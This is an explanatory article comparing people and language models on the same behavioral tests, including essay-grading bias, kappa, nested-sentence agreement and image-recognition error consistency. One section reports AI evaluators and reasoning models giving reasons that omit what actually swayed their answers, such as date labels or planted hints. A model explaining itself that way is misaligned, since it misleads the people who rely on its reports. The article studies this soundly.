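# Testing people and AI systems with the same behavioral probes

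## What it means to give people and models the same test

Psychologists often study people by presenting a controlled input, changing one thing about it, and recording how the answers change. Researchers now study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in much the same way, and some give people and models the same test to compare them. The comparison is useful in practice because models have taken over part of the work of grading essays, screening job applications and checking other models' answers, and a common way to judge how well they do it is to compare them with people on the same task.

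A behavioral probe is a controlled input, or a controlled change to an input, that a researcher uses to see how it affects the output. The person or model that answers is the respondent. In essay grading, for example, a researcher could copy a student's essay, add spelling mistakes to the copy, and leave everything else alone. The two versions are a matched pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for one feature. If graders score the argument lower in the misspelled copy, the spelling is responsible, since nothing else differs.

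Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, gave this probe to 51 trainee teachers of English in Kiel and Basel. The essays were by secondary-school pupils learning English. Each essay had two versions, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and one with seven, and no teacher saw both versions of the same essay. With more errors, the overall score fell from 3.99 to 3.32 on a six-level scale. Spelling may legitimately count toward that score, but it should not affect the score for how well a writer supports an argument, which also fell, from 2.84 to 2.64 on a four-level scale. Four of the five other scores that spelling should not affect fell too.

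Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) ran a similar probe on models in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote answers to 20 essay questions, added spelling, punctuation and grammar errors to a copy of each, and had two models grade both versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalize spelling, grammar or style. The models were Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, both well behind the current best. LLaMA still graded the flawed copies 0.60 points lower on average, and Qwen graded them 0.30 points lower. The same kinds of errors barely lowered the grades for mathematics and programming answers.

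LLaMA's 0.60 and the teachers' 0.20 for argument are both about 7% of their scales, but little should be read into the match, because the essays differed, the model study included grammar errors as well as spelling errors, and only the models were explicitly told to ignore such errors. A different system can also behave quite differently. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, built a scoring system on GPT-5-generation models to rate how students would handle situations such as a quarrel in a group project, and designed it to disregard writing quality. When they randomly altered 30% of the characters in the answers, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 out of 5. It fell to 1.70 when they altered half the characters. "Models penalize bad spelling" is therefore too broad a claim, since each result applies to a particular model, given particular instructions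 and a change of a particular size.

To show that a feature causes a difference in scores, a test needs matched pairs, which differ only in that feature. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, compared model and human scores and found that models were harsher than people on longer essays with minor spelling or grammar errors. But such essays may differ from others in many ways at once, so the errors may not be what lowers the score.

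### Why researchers do not simply ask for reasons

Asking graders whether the spelling swayed them gives weak evidence, whether they are people or models, though it would be easier.

The classic demonstration is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, though all four were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly do not observe the process behind a choice but supply a plausible cause, and that they are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. They also admitted that they had picked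 situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies cannot be used to estimate how often people are wrong in general.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran essentially the same experiment on six AI evaluators, language models that score or compare outputs. Each evaluator chose the better of two texts and gave a reason. The researchers labeled the texts as dating from 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons on those questions, though it swayed their choices about as much as GPT-4o's. On creative writing, even these two almost never mentioned it.

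All six are older models. Newer ones write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which sometimes gives a better record. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint about 40% of the time in the worst model and about 90% in the best. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave a larger and more recent group of models hints about what a user would like to hear. Every model was less likely to record its decision to follow the hint when the hint came through a tool, for example in a retrieved email, than when it was in the user's own message.

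Self-reports can still be informative. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality, and then said how much weight they had given each one. Their stated weights correlated with the weights worked out from their choices at 0.57 on average for films and at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes. Observers who saw the same choices guessed the weights less accurately, which suggests that the choosers had some inside knowledge.

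Researchers have given models a comparable test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work in which a model that had learned to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model that had learned from records of the first. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the set-ups it examined, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model's self-report. In both the favorable and unfavorable studies, researchers needed the behavior to check whether the report was true. Behavior is also most of what outsiders can study in commercial models whose inner workings are closed to them.

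### Accuracy, bias, noise and shared errors

A researcher can use the same probe to measure how accurate, biased, and noisy a respondent is, and whether its errors fall on the same items as another respondent's. People tend to confuse these four properties, and a single accuracy score doesn't show the other three.

Bias is a systematic shift in answers that comes from a feature that should not matter, or a systematic deviation from a reference such as an expert panel's scores. Noise is unsystematic variation in answers to the same input, within one respondent or between respondents. Consistency is how often a respondent gives the same answer when given the same input again or an equivalent one.

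Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same ten essays, five of which deserve to pass, and each grader gets eight right. Grader A fails two good essays, both badly spelled, and does the same a month later. Grader B passes one weak essay and fails one good one, for no reason anyone can find in the text. A month later, B again gets eight right but makes the two mistakes on different essays. A model grades the same ten essays and makes the same two mistakes as A.

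| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on first reading | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Kind of error | both too harsh, both on badly spelled essays | one too harsh, one too lenient |
| Same answer on second reading | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Errors shared with the model | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A and B are equally accurate, but their mistakes need different remedies. If B reads each essay several times and goes with the majority, that should remove most of the mistakes. A could read the essays a hundred times and still get the same two wrong. It also matters which of them is paired with the model. A and the model agree on all ten essays, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the two that both got wrong. B and the model disagree on four essays, which include all of their mistakes, so a third reader who settled the disagreements correctly would bring the total to ten. This is called complementarity,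 where people and models err on different items, so a combination could be more accurate than either alone.

Jadhav and colleagues measured accuracy as well as bias, and found that the two models' scores differed from human scores by about 0.9 points on average. But they set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, at or near zero, and this removed most of the noise from the models' scores. The trainee teachers scored each essay only once, so there is no way to tell how much a teacher's score for the same essay would have changed a week later.

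### Agreement beyond chance

Measuring whether two respondents agree is less simple than it looks, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often even if neither reads the essays. Chance-corrected agreement takes out the part that their answer rates alone would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

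Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 essays and agree on 80. If their decisions were independent, both would pass an essay with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their expected agreement would be 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Their agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect, which is much less impressive than "80%".

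Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate. If each grader had passed only half the essays, expected agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Two graders who each fail five essays out of 100, never the same ones, agree on 90% but have a kappa slightly below zero. Low values also occur in real research. Young reports that automatic methods for deciding whether a model's reasoning had acknowledged a hint agreed with a kappa as low as 0.06 for one type of hint, which is a reason to treat the exact acknowledgment rates with some caution.

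Kappa measures agreement rather than correctness, so two graders with the same prejudice can reach a kappa of 1. Essay-scoring research has relied heavily on a weighted version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, although *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) argues for also auditing severity (a tendency to score all work low) and halo (an overall impression that influences separate scores). Vision researchers apply the kappa formula to right and wrong answers instead of passes and fails, and call the result error consistency.

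### Conditions that can differ while the question stays the same

A person and a model can see the same words but take different tests if the testing conditions differ. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) takes up a distinction between performance and competence drawn by the philosopher and psychologist Chaz Firestone. A score may reflect how someone ran the test more than what the respondent can do.

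- Instructions. In a second study with 66 trainee teachers, Jansen and colleagues warned 30 of them that spelling errors sway graders. The effect of spelling shrank on three of the six scales it should not touch. One sentence was enough to change the measured bias.
- Practice. Volunteers may get worked examples and feedback before the scored part begins, while a model gets the bare question, or the reverse.
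- Time. People tire and work against a clock. The nearest equivalent for a model is a cap on how much reasoning it may write before it answers.
- Tools. A volunteer may have a calculator, a dictionary or, in an online study, a chatbot open in another window. A model may have web search and the means to run code, or neither.
- Answer format, and the format of the question with it. Researchers have turned picture puzzles into strings of digits so that a text-only model could attempt them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected, in an interview with Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, that this spares the model the visual part of the task.
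- Motivation. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies of people answering mathematics questions, some with a chatbot's help. The group with payment for correct answers had the higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons. It is not obvious what would count as the same incentive for a model. *Artificial Effort* (2026) sets out a design that offers models payment in words only, to see whether they react as people do.
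- Number of attempts. A person usually answers once. A researcher can put a question to a model twenty times, and the first, the best and the typical answer of the twenty are different measurements.
- Pooling of answers. The teachers' 3.99 and 3.32 are averages over 51 people. To set such a figure beside one run of one model is to compare a committee with an individual.
- Earlier exposure to the test. Heaven describes how the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 programming problems from a competition website. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021, when its training data ended, and none out of ten from afterward.

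Some differences between the human and model tests are easy to remove. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that converts existing psychology experiments for use with models, gives models the same instructions, materials and answer options that the human participants saw. Other conditions have to be decided case by case, and identical treatment is not always best. A teacher who saw both versions of an essay would probably notice, so Jansen and colleagues showed each teacher only one. A model that starts every conversation afresh can grade both versions without recognizing either, which gives a cleaner measurement than copying the human procedure exactly.

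### Whether the test measures the same thing

Even if every condition is matched, a test built for people may measure something else in a model, or nothing in particular. Mitchell told Heaven that when a machine takes an intelligence test, the result "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human". Someone who passes a bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, but that inference is based on experience with people and may not hold for models.

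Psychometricians, who study the design of psychological tests, say that a test has measurement invariance if two respondents with the same amount of the trait it is supposed to measure have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Formally, P(X | ξ, group) = P(X | ξ), where X is the answers and ξ is the trait. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this condition to models. Without measurement invariance, a difference in scores between groups may come from the test and not from the trait, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out.

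The evidence for the objection is strong for questionnaires. These often include items with opposite wording, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which the correlation between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in models, which tended to agree with both or with neither. Response bias, the habit of answering a certain way whatever the item says, accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in models'. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews research which found that rewording the questions can give the same model nearly the opposite personality. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tried tests of sexism, racism and morality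 on 17 models and also warns against using human tests in this way.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require measurement invariance. *GYROval* notes that a well-known survey index of human values lacks it across countries, so a rule that barred every comparison between people and models without it would also bar many comparisons between people.

The objection also has less force against a matched pair than against a questionnaire. A personality score is an inference about a hidden trait, but the spelling probe can show that the errors lowered the grade without any such inference. The student loses 0.60 points regardless of what happened inside the grader. The difficulty returns when someone claims that the teacher and the model have the same bias, because equal drops in a score can have quite different causes. Finding out whether the two respond alike beyond this one case would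 take further probes with other kinds of error and text.

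## Nested sentences: people had training and the models did not

People and models can get different amounts of practice before a test, and a long-running comparison in linguistics depended on that difference. The comparison concerned sentences such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous." A clause about the boy sits inside a clause about the actors, so readers have to remember the actors until they reach the verb "are." Linguists call this center-embedding, and readers soon get lost when a writer nests further clauses inside the inner one. The structure matters to linguists because Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar treats the ability to build structures inside structures as basic to human language. If a network that only learned to predict words can handle center-embedding, that ability may not need to be innate.

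The test stops the sentence after "daughters" and asks for the next word, "interrupts" or "interrupt". The subject is "boy", so "interrupts" is correct, but the nouns on either side of "boy" are plural. Each of the three nouns can be singular (S) or plural (P), which gives eight patterns, and the example above is PSP. Changing the number of one noun produces a matched pair. The model doesn't have to write anything, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. It is correct if

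P("interrupts" | beginning of the sentence) > P("interrupt" | beginning of the sentence)

and guessing would produce 50% errors.

Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people on nested sentences in 2021 and Transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, in 2022. The Transformers did better than chance overall but worse than chance on PSP, and GPT-3 later did no better than chance on PSP. Language models therefore seemed to handle nested sentences less reliably than people.

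Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had done 40 practice trials before the test, covering every type of sentence, with feedback after each answer, while the models got only the beginning of a sentence. Both choices were normal in their own fields, but a bare fragment gives a model no sign that correct grammar is wanted. Models learn from all kinds of text, including hurried forum comments, so a model that predicts how people continue nested sentences will sometimes predict a mistake. When Lampinen searched the training text of his own models for sentences of a similar shape, he found 181 and read 50. Of these, 43 were nested, and at least seven of those contained clear grammatical errors.

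### What two example sentences changed

Lampinen, of Google DeepMind, tested the company's Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, and a version one-tenth its size. He put a few correct sentences in front of each test item. The short prompt had two, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." The long prompt had eight. Only one or two of those had the structure of the test items, and none came from the hardest patterns. He wrote three versions of each prompt and kept the test's vocabulary out of them.

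The table shows how often Chinchilla chose the wrong inner verb. The last column, from Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data, shows how often people missed an inner-verb error the first time they encountered one in each pattern after practice.

| Nouns, in order | Chinchilla, no examples | Chinchilla, two examples | Chinchilla, eight examples | People, first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 25.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
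| SSP | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 32.7% |
| SPS | 14.9% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| SPP | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| PSS | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 61.8% |
| PSP | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 53.7% |
| PPS | 8.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| PPP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

Adding two ordinary sentences to the prompt cut the PSP error rate from 92% to 19%. With the same prompts, the smaller model had PSP error rates of 25% and 22%, so the result doesn't depend on the model being very large.

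An error rate of 92% is also too high for guesswork. With no examples, Chinchilla did worst when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun, and it made no errors at all when both were plural. In other words it had a bias toward the plural verb. Averaged over the eight patterns, its error rate without help was 32%, against 33% for the people, so the average would have hidden the problem completely. Lampinen suggests, without having tested it, that several influences add up:

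log P(verb form) ≈ support from the sentence and its context + fixed bias toward that form + noise

The support is strong enough to outweigh the bias in easy sentences, but it is weak in hard ones, so the bias decides the answer. Example sentences would help by strengthening the support.

The human figures are less certain than the model figures. They come from 55 people, so the 54% for PSP has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The participants also did a somewhat different task, in Italian, in which they looked for a grammatical error anywhere up to the end of the sentence. Someone reluctant to report errors would miss many of them even without having any trouble with nesting. Lampinen concludes only that the data don't show people beating chance on PSP at first. People may have improved with practice, since the odds of an error fell by about a fifth with each further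 PSP item, but with only five such items per person this could be chance (p = 0.063).

### Did the examples make the test easier?

Lampinen tested whether the nested examples made the test easier rather than fairer by letting the model copy their structure. When Lampinen replaced them with sentences like "The scientist researches what the teachers see", in which each subject gets its verb before the next subject appears, Chinchilla still made far fewer PSP errors than people. Nested examples reduced the errors further, so some of the benefit came from seeing the structure, but people had also seen it during their practice.

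He also made the test harder without changing the eight examples. Adding two plural phrases just before the verb raised the PSP error rate only to about 20%. Adding another level of nesting, deeper than anything in the prompt, raised it to 39%. If the examples had taught a shortcut such as "match the nearest noun", the extra phrases should have raised the error rate more than the extra nesting did.

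Other results give the objection more support. A plain instruction to complete the sentences carefully and with correct grammar barely helped Chinchilla, though a person would have needed little more to understand the task. (Chinchilla is a text predictor without the later training that makes chatbots follow instructions.) Introducing the sentences as examples from an expert linguist helped more, but performance on PSP stayed worse than chance. When Lampinen shuffled his example sentences into new prompts without balancing singulars and plurals, errors rose noticeably, in some cases to about the human level.

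A reasonable rule is that help may explain the task but not reveal the answers. Lampinen's prompts follow this rule and contain much less help than the practice people received. The results show that Chinchilla can track the right noun in a suitable context, but finding out whether it does so as readily as a person would require testing people without practice. We can't tell from the existing data, because the practice trials never included a PSP sentence with an error.

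### What a system can do and what it shows

This dispute rests on a distinction that also comes from Chomsky, between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion, under constraints such as limited memory. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it. Babies' clumsiness, for example, can hide what they know about gravity. They drop toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Fairer conditions can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

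Firestone proposes three ways to equalize the constraints on people and machines. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, for example by filtering its images through a model of the eye. They can give people a machine's limitation, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels. Or they can adapt the task to each respondent, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers. Lampinen's prompts are closest to this last approach, since the models got a few sentences in place of the 40 trials with feedback that people got.

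Some differences between people and models remain when they face similar constraints. Firestone describes a test in which nine image-recognition networks had to classify two shapes as the same or different, and all performed at or near chance. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so few differences in constraints could explain the gap.

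Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models and describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can hide an ability:

- Side demands of the task. A model may do worse when a researcher asks it which of two sentences is better English than when the researcher simply compares the probabilities it gives them. Millière and Rathkopf place Lampinen's case here, because the people's training had eased a demand that the models still faced.
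- Too little computation. A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out intermediate steps.
- Interference inside the network. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic can develop a general method while memorized answers still get in its way.

A determined defender could explain away any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf limit this excuse with two conditions. The factor blamed for the failure must lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability being tested. Chinchilla's case meets both. It made fewer errors when Lampinen supplied the context, and recognizing that the task calls for correct grammar is separate from tracking which noun goes with which verb. If no change to the test brought out the ability, there would be little reason to think the model had it.

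Comparisons can also go wrong by scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability, which Buckner (2021) calls "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* He disputes, for example, the complaint that networks need millions of pictures while a child learns from a single example. He takes the frame rate of human vision to be ten to twelve images per second, so ten minutes with a new toy gives a child 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. Because the brain also replays memories during sleep, he puts the total roughly in the tens of thousands, though he admits that it is hard to say what should count. Buckner leaves language aside, but Lampinen makes the same kind of argument about nested sentences. A model error rate of 39% at the deepest level of nesting looks like a failure to grasp grammar only if one assumes that people would do well, but trained people did worse on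 easier sentences.

### When people and models got the same questions

Matching the conditions does not always help the models. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) gave 400 people and seven models the same 40 questions without worked examples. The sentences were simple and had no nesting. One question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." They asked each question three times to measure consistency. They report 26,680 answers in all, but the 24,000 human and 1,680 model answers they describe add up to 25,680.

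As a group, the models were no better than chance. The fitted statistics imply that a typical person got about 96% right and gave the same answer all three times on about 91% of questions. The models' consistency ranged from 66% to 83%. The models were more accurate when told to answer in one word, but the instruction made no difference to people, so part of the accuracy gap came from the answer format.

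The models' scores varied widely, however. Llama 2 and Falcon got 66% right, and ChatGPT-4 got 83%. Dentella and colleagues respond by comparing ChatGPT-4 with the 51 people who made no mistakes. But those people are the top eighth of the sample, selected after the fact, and each had 60 answers to get right, while ChatGPT-4 had 240. The typical person is a better comparison and still scored higher than ChatGPT-4. The results are good evidence about seven models from the winter of 2023–24. Dentella and colleagues conclude much more broadly that AI models lack a real understanding of language, which fits poorly with ChatGPT-4's score of 83% on yes-or-no questions.

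Three of the same researchers have also accused the other side of unfair testing. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024) responds to Jennifer Hu and colleagues, who had reanalyzed an earlier grammar test by Leivada's team. In the original test, people saw one sentence at a time and said whether it was grammatical. Hu's team counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, and reported near-perfect scores. Leivada and colleagues call it a double standard to judge people on single sentences and models on pairs. They looked for a single probability cutoff that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the best one sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for one version of GPT-3 and 58% for another.

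The same objection applies to Lampinen's study, where the models chose between two verb forms and the people had to notice an error unprompted. But a probability cutoff is a harsh test, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and how common its words are. Leivada and colleagues reply that people don't need a comparison sentence, so a model that needs one differs from them. Comparing probabilities is a good test of whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, but it can't show that the model would match people at spotting errors.

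They warn that doing well on one task does not make a model's language human-like. They also say, of their own earlier result, that doing badly on one task does not predict failure on all others.

### Newer models

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models newer than Chinchilla and GPT-2 on sentences with two levels of nesting. One example was "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by a question about whom the student liked. People got 32% right, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both since overtaken by newer models, got 98%.

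This time the conditions favored the models. People saw the sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and were marked wrong if they didn't answer within five seconds. The models received the whole sentence, along with a few worked examples of simpler ones. The 32% therefore reflects memory and speed as well as grammar, and people who could reread the sentence would probably do better.

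GPT-5 had more trouble with sentences that invite a wrong first reading, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." With little reasoning, it got 47% of these right, compared with 26% for people. More reasoning raised its score by about 42 points, a clear case of the computation limit that Millière and Rathkopf describe. The misleading word order explains very little of the low human score. When asked whether the man hunted the deer, only 13% of people gave the official answer, "no", and only 19% did when the sentence was reordered to prevent the misreading ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"). Most people evidently assume that he was hunting the deer in either version.

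*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested three models, each with and without extended reasoning, on sentences with up to six levels of nesting. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. On the easiest questions at six levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning got 81% right when the events were plausible and 43% when they were odd, as when a mailman prescribes medicine. With reasoning, it got 95% and 92%. The plausible and odd sentences share a structure but use different words, so they are not strictly matched pairs. Still, the 38-point gap nearly disappears with reasoning, which suggests that the model had been relying on meaning.

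Madhusudan and colleagues also report that people respond to nesting differently from models, but they tested only 24 volunteers, three for each sentence, with one plausible and one odd sentence at each level. On the plausible sentences, human accuracy was 83% at one level, 67% at two, 39% at three and 72% at four. People are unlikely to find four levels easier than two, and with three readers per sentence, one easy item or one careful reader could produce the rise at four levels.

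## Image recognition: whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

A person and a neural network that each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly may have missed different ones. Researchers therefore have to compare their answers picture by picture to find out whether the network recognizes objects in anything like the way people do, or whether a person would catch its mistakes.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared which pictures ten people and sixteen networks got wrong. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks were trained to choose among 1,000 narrower classes, so the researchers averaged the probabilities within each category. The score for "dog", for example, was the average over all dog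 breeds.

Ordinary photographs left few errors to compare, because people and networks both got about 96% of them right. Most of the comparison therefore used altered pictures:

- 1,280 pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, where the correct answer was the shape
- 160 line drawings, made by running photographs through an edge detector
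- 160 black silhouettes

### Calculating error consistency

Error consistency applies the kappa formula from essay grading to right and wrong answers. Suppose two respondents have accuracies a₁ and a₂, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability a₁a₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), so

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two respondents who are each 90% accurate have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 88 of 100 pictures, their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. They share four errors, compared with the one expected by chance, and each makes six more alone. As Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, two equally accurate respondents would score 0.33 if one copied a third of the other's answers and worked out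 the rest independently.

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. People had an error consistency of 0.07 with ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, and 0.08 with AlexNet, an older network from 2012. CORnet-S, which its designers had presented as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects, was no more consistent with people than ResNet-50 was. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.71 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very likely using different strategies. They added that pooling the answers of several networks may help less than hoped, since the networks tend to miss the same pictures.

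### Unequal accuracy limits the score

Part of the gap between 0.33 and 0.07 was unavoidable. If one respondent gets 80% of the pictures right and another gets 20%, they must disagree on at least 60% of them. In general, for accuracies a₁ and a₂, observed agreement can't be higher than 1 − |a₁ − a₂| or lower than |a₁ + a₂ − 1|. Error consistency can therefore reach 1 only when the two accuracies are equal. If one respondent makes no errors, the score is zero whatever the other's accuracy.

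The table applies the upper limit to the average accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues reported.

| Pictures | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

ResNet-50's error consistency of 0.07 on the conflicting pictures was thus more than half of the highest score it could have had. On line drawings, its score would have been almost zero even if people had recognized every picture that it recognized. ResNet-50 mostly went by texture, while people went by shape. The low accuracies are already evidence of this difference, and the low error consistency adds little to it. Silhouettes gave a fairer test, and on those the networks that were better at ordinary photographs also made more human-like errors.

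The same limit applies to current comparisons. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% and GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. With accuracies that far apart, error consistency can't exceed about 0.01, so calculating it would be pointless.

### What a high score would prove

Geirhos and colleagues describe shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same list but use different steps.

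Shared errors can also come from the choice of pictures. If two respondents both name 100 clear pictures correctly and guess independently among 16 categories on 100 illegible ones, their error consistency over all 200 pictures is about 0.88, because both succeed on the clear ones and nearly always fail on the rest. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the score separately for each level of distortion and averaging the results, as Geirhos's group did in a larger benchmark in 2021.

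In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted that benchmark's pictures by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. At the most severe levels, people were guessing and their agreement with one another collapsed, so those pictures can't show whether a network is human-like. When the distortions were mild or moderately severe, networks trained on captioned pictures came closest to people, but no network agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

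Two respondents can share a strategy and still have low error consistency, because lapses of attention and lucky guesses lower the score. People presumably recognize objects in broadly similar ways, yet their error consistency with one another was only 0.33 on the conflicting pictures. A score between a person and a network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score between two people on the same pictures.

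### How many pictures a comparison needs

Researchers had usually reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculated the margins for the 2021 benchmark, which covered 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered picture. They drew pictures at random from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. They did this 10,000 times and used the range of the middle 95% of scores as the margin of error.

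People still agreed with one another about which pictures are hard more than networks agreed with people, so the main finding held up. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbors. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second best in error consistency with people. The rankings are still somewhat useful, though. Klein and colleagues found an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 between the original 2021 ranking and the recalculated ones, which means that about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order.

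The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of pictures. In simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide at 400 pictures, which is about as large as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pictures, so it would be about 0.3 for 160 pictures and 0.13 for 1,000.

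High accuracy makes the problem worse because it leaves few errors to count. In the example with two respondents at 90%, one more shared error would raise the score from 0.33 to 0.44. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per respondent and an accuracy of around 75%.

### A fifth of a second against every pixel

The human and network tests also differed in viewing conditions. In the 2021 benchmark, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to stop further processing. People take in coarse shapes but little fine detail in that time, while a network receives every pixel.

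In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) imposed a similar limit on networks by blurring their pictures. This follows one of Firestone's remedies, which is to give the machine a human limitation. Blurring raised error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37 for OpenCLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the web. That closed more than half of the gap to the 0.43 measured between people, without any retraining.

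The researchers had chosen the blur strength that worked best on this benchmark, which could exaggerate the gain. But a filter based on 1979 measurements of what people can see at such short exposures did almost as well. The blur also lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, and a network can score higher when its accuracy is closer to theirs. Similar accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Imagen, an image generator turned into a classifier, was 71% accurate but scored only 0.31.

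Wolff and colleagues also calculated the highest error consistency that any network could achieve on the benchmark at each level of accuracy. This maximum peaks at 0.67, for a network that classifies about 67% of the images correctly, and falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A network that is more accurate than people will therefore tend to score as less similar to them on this measure, whatever its strategy.

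### Networks that do better than people

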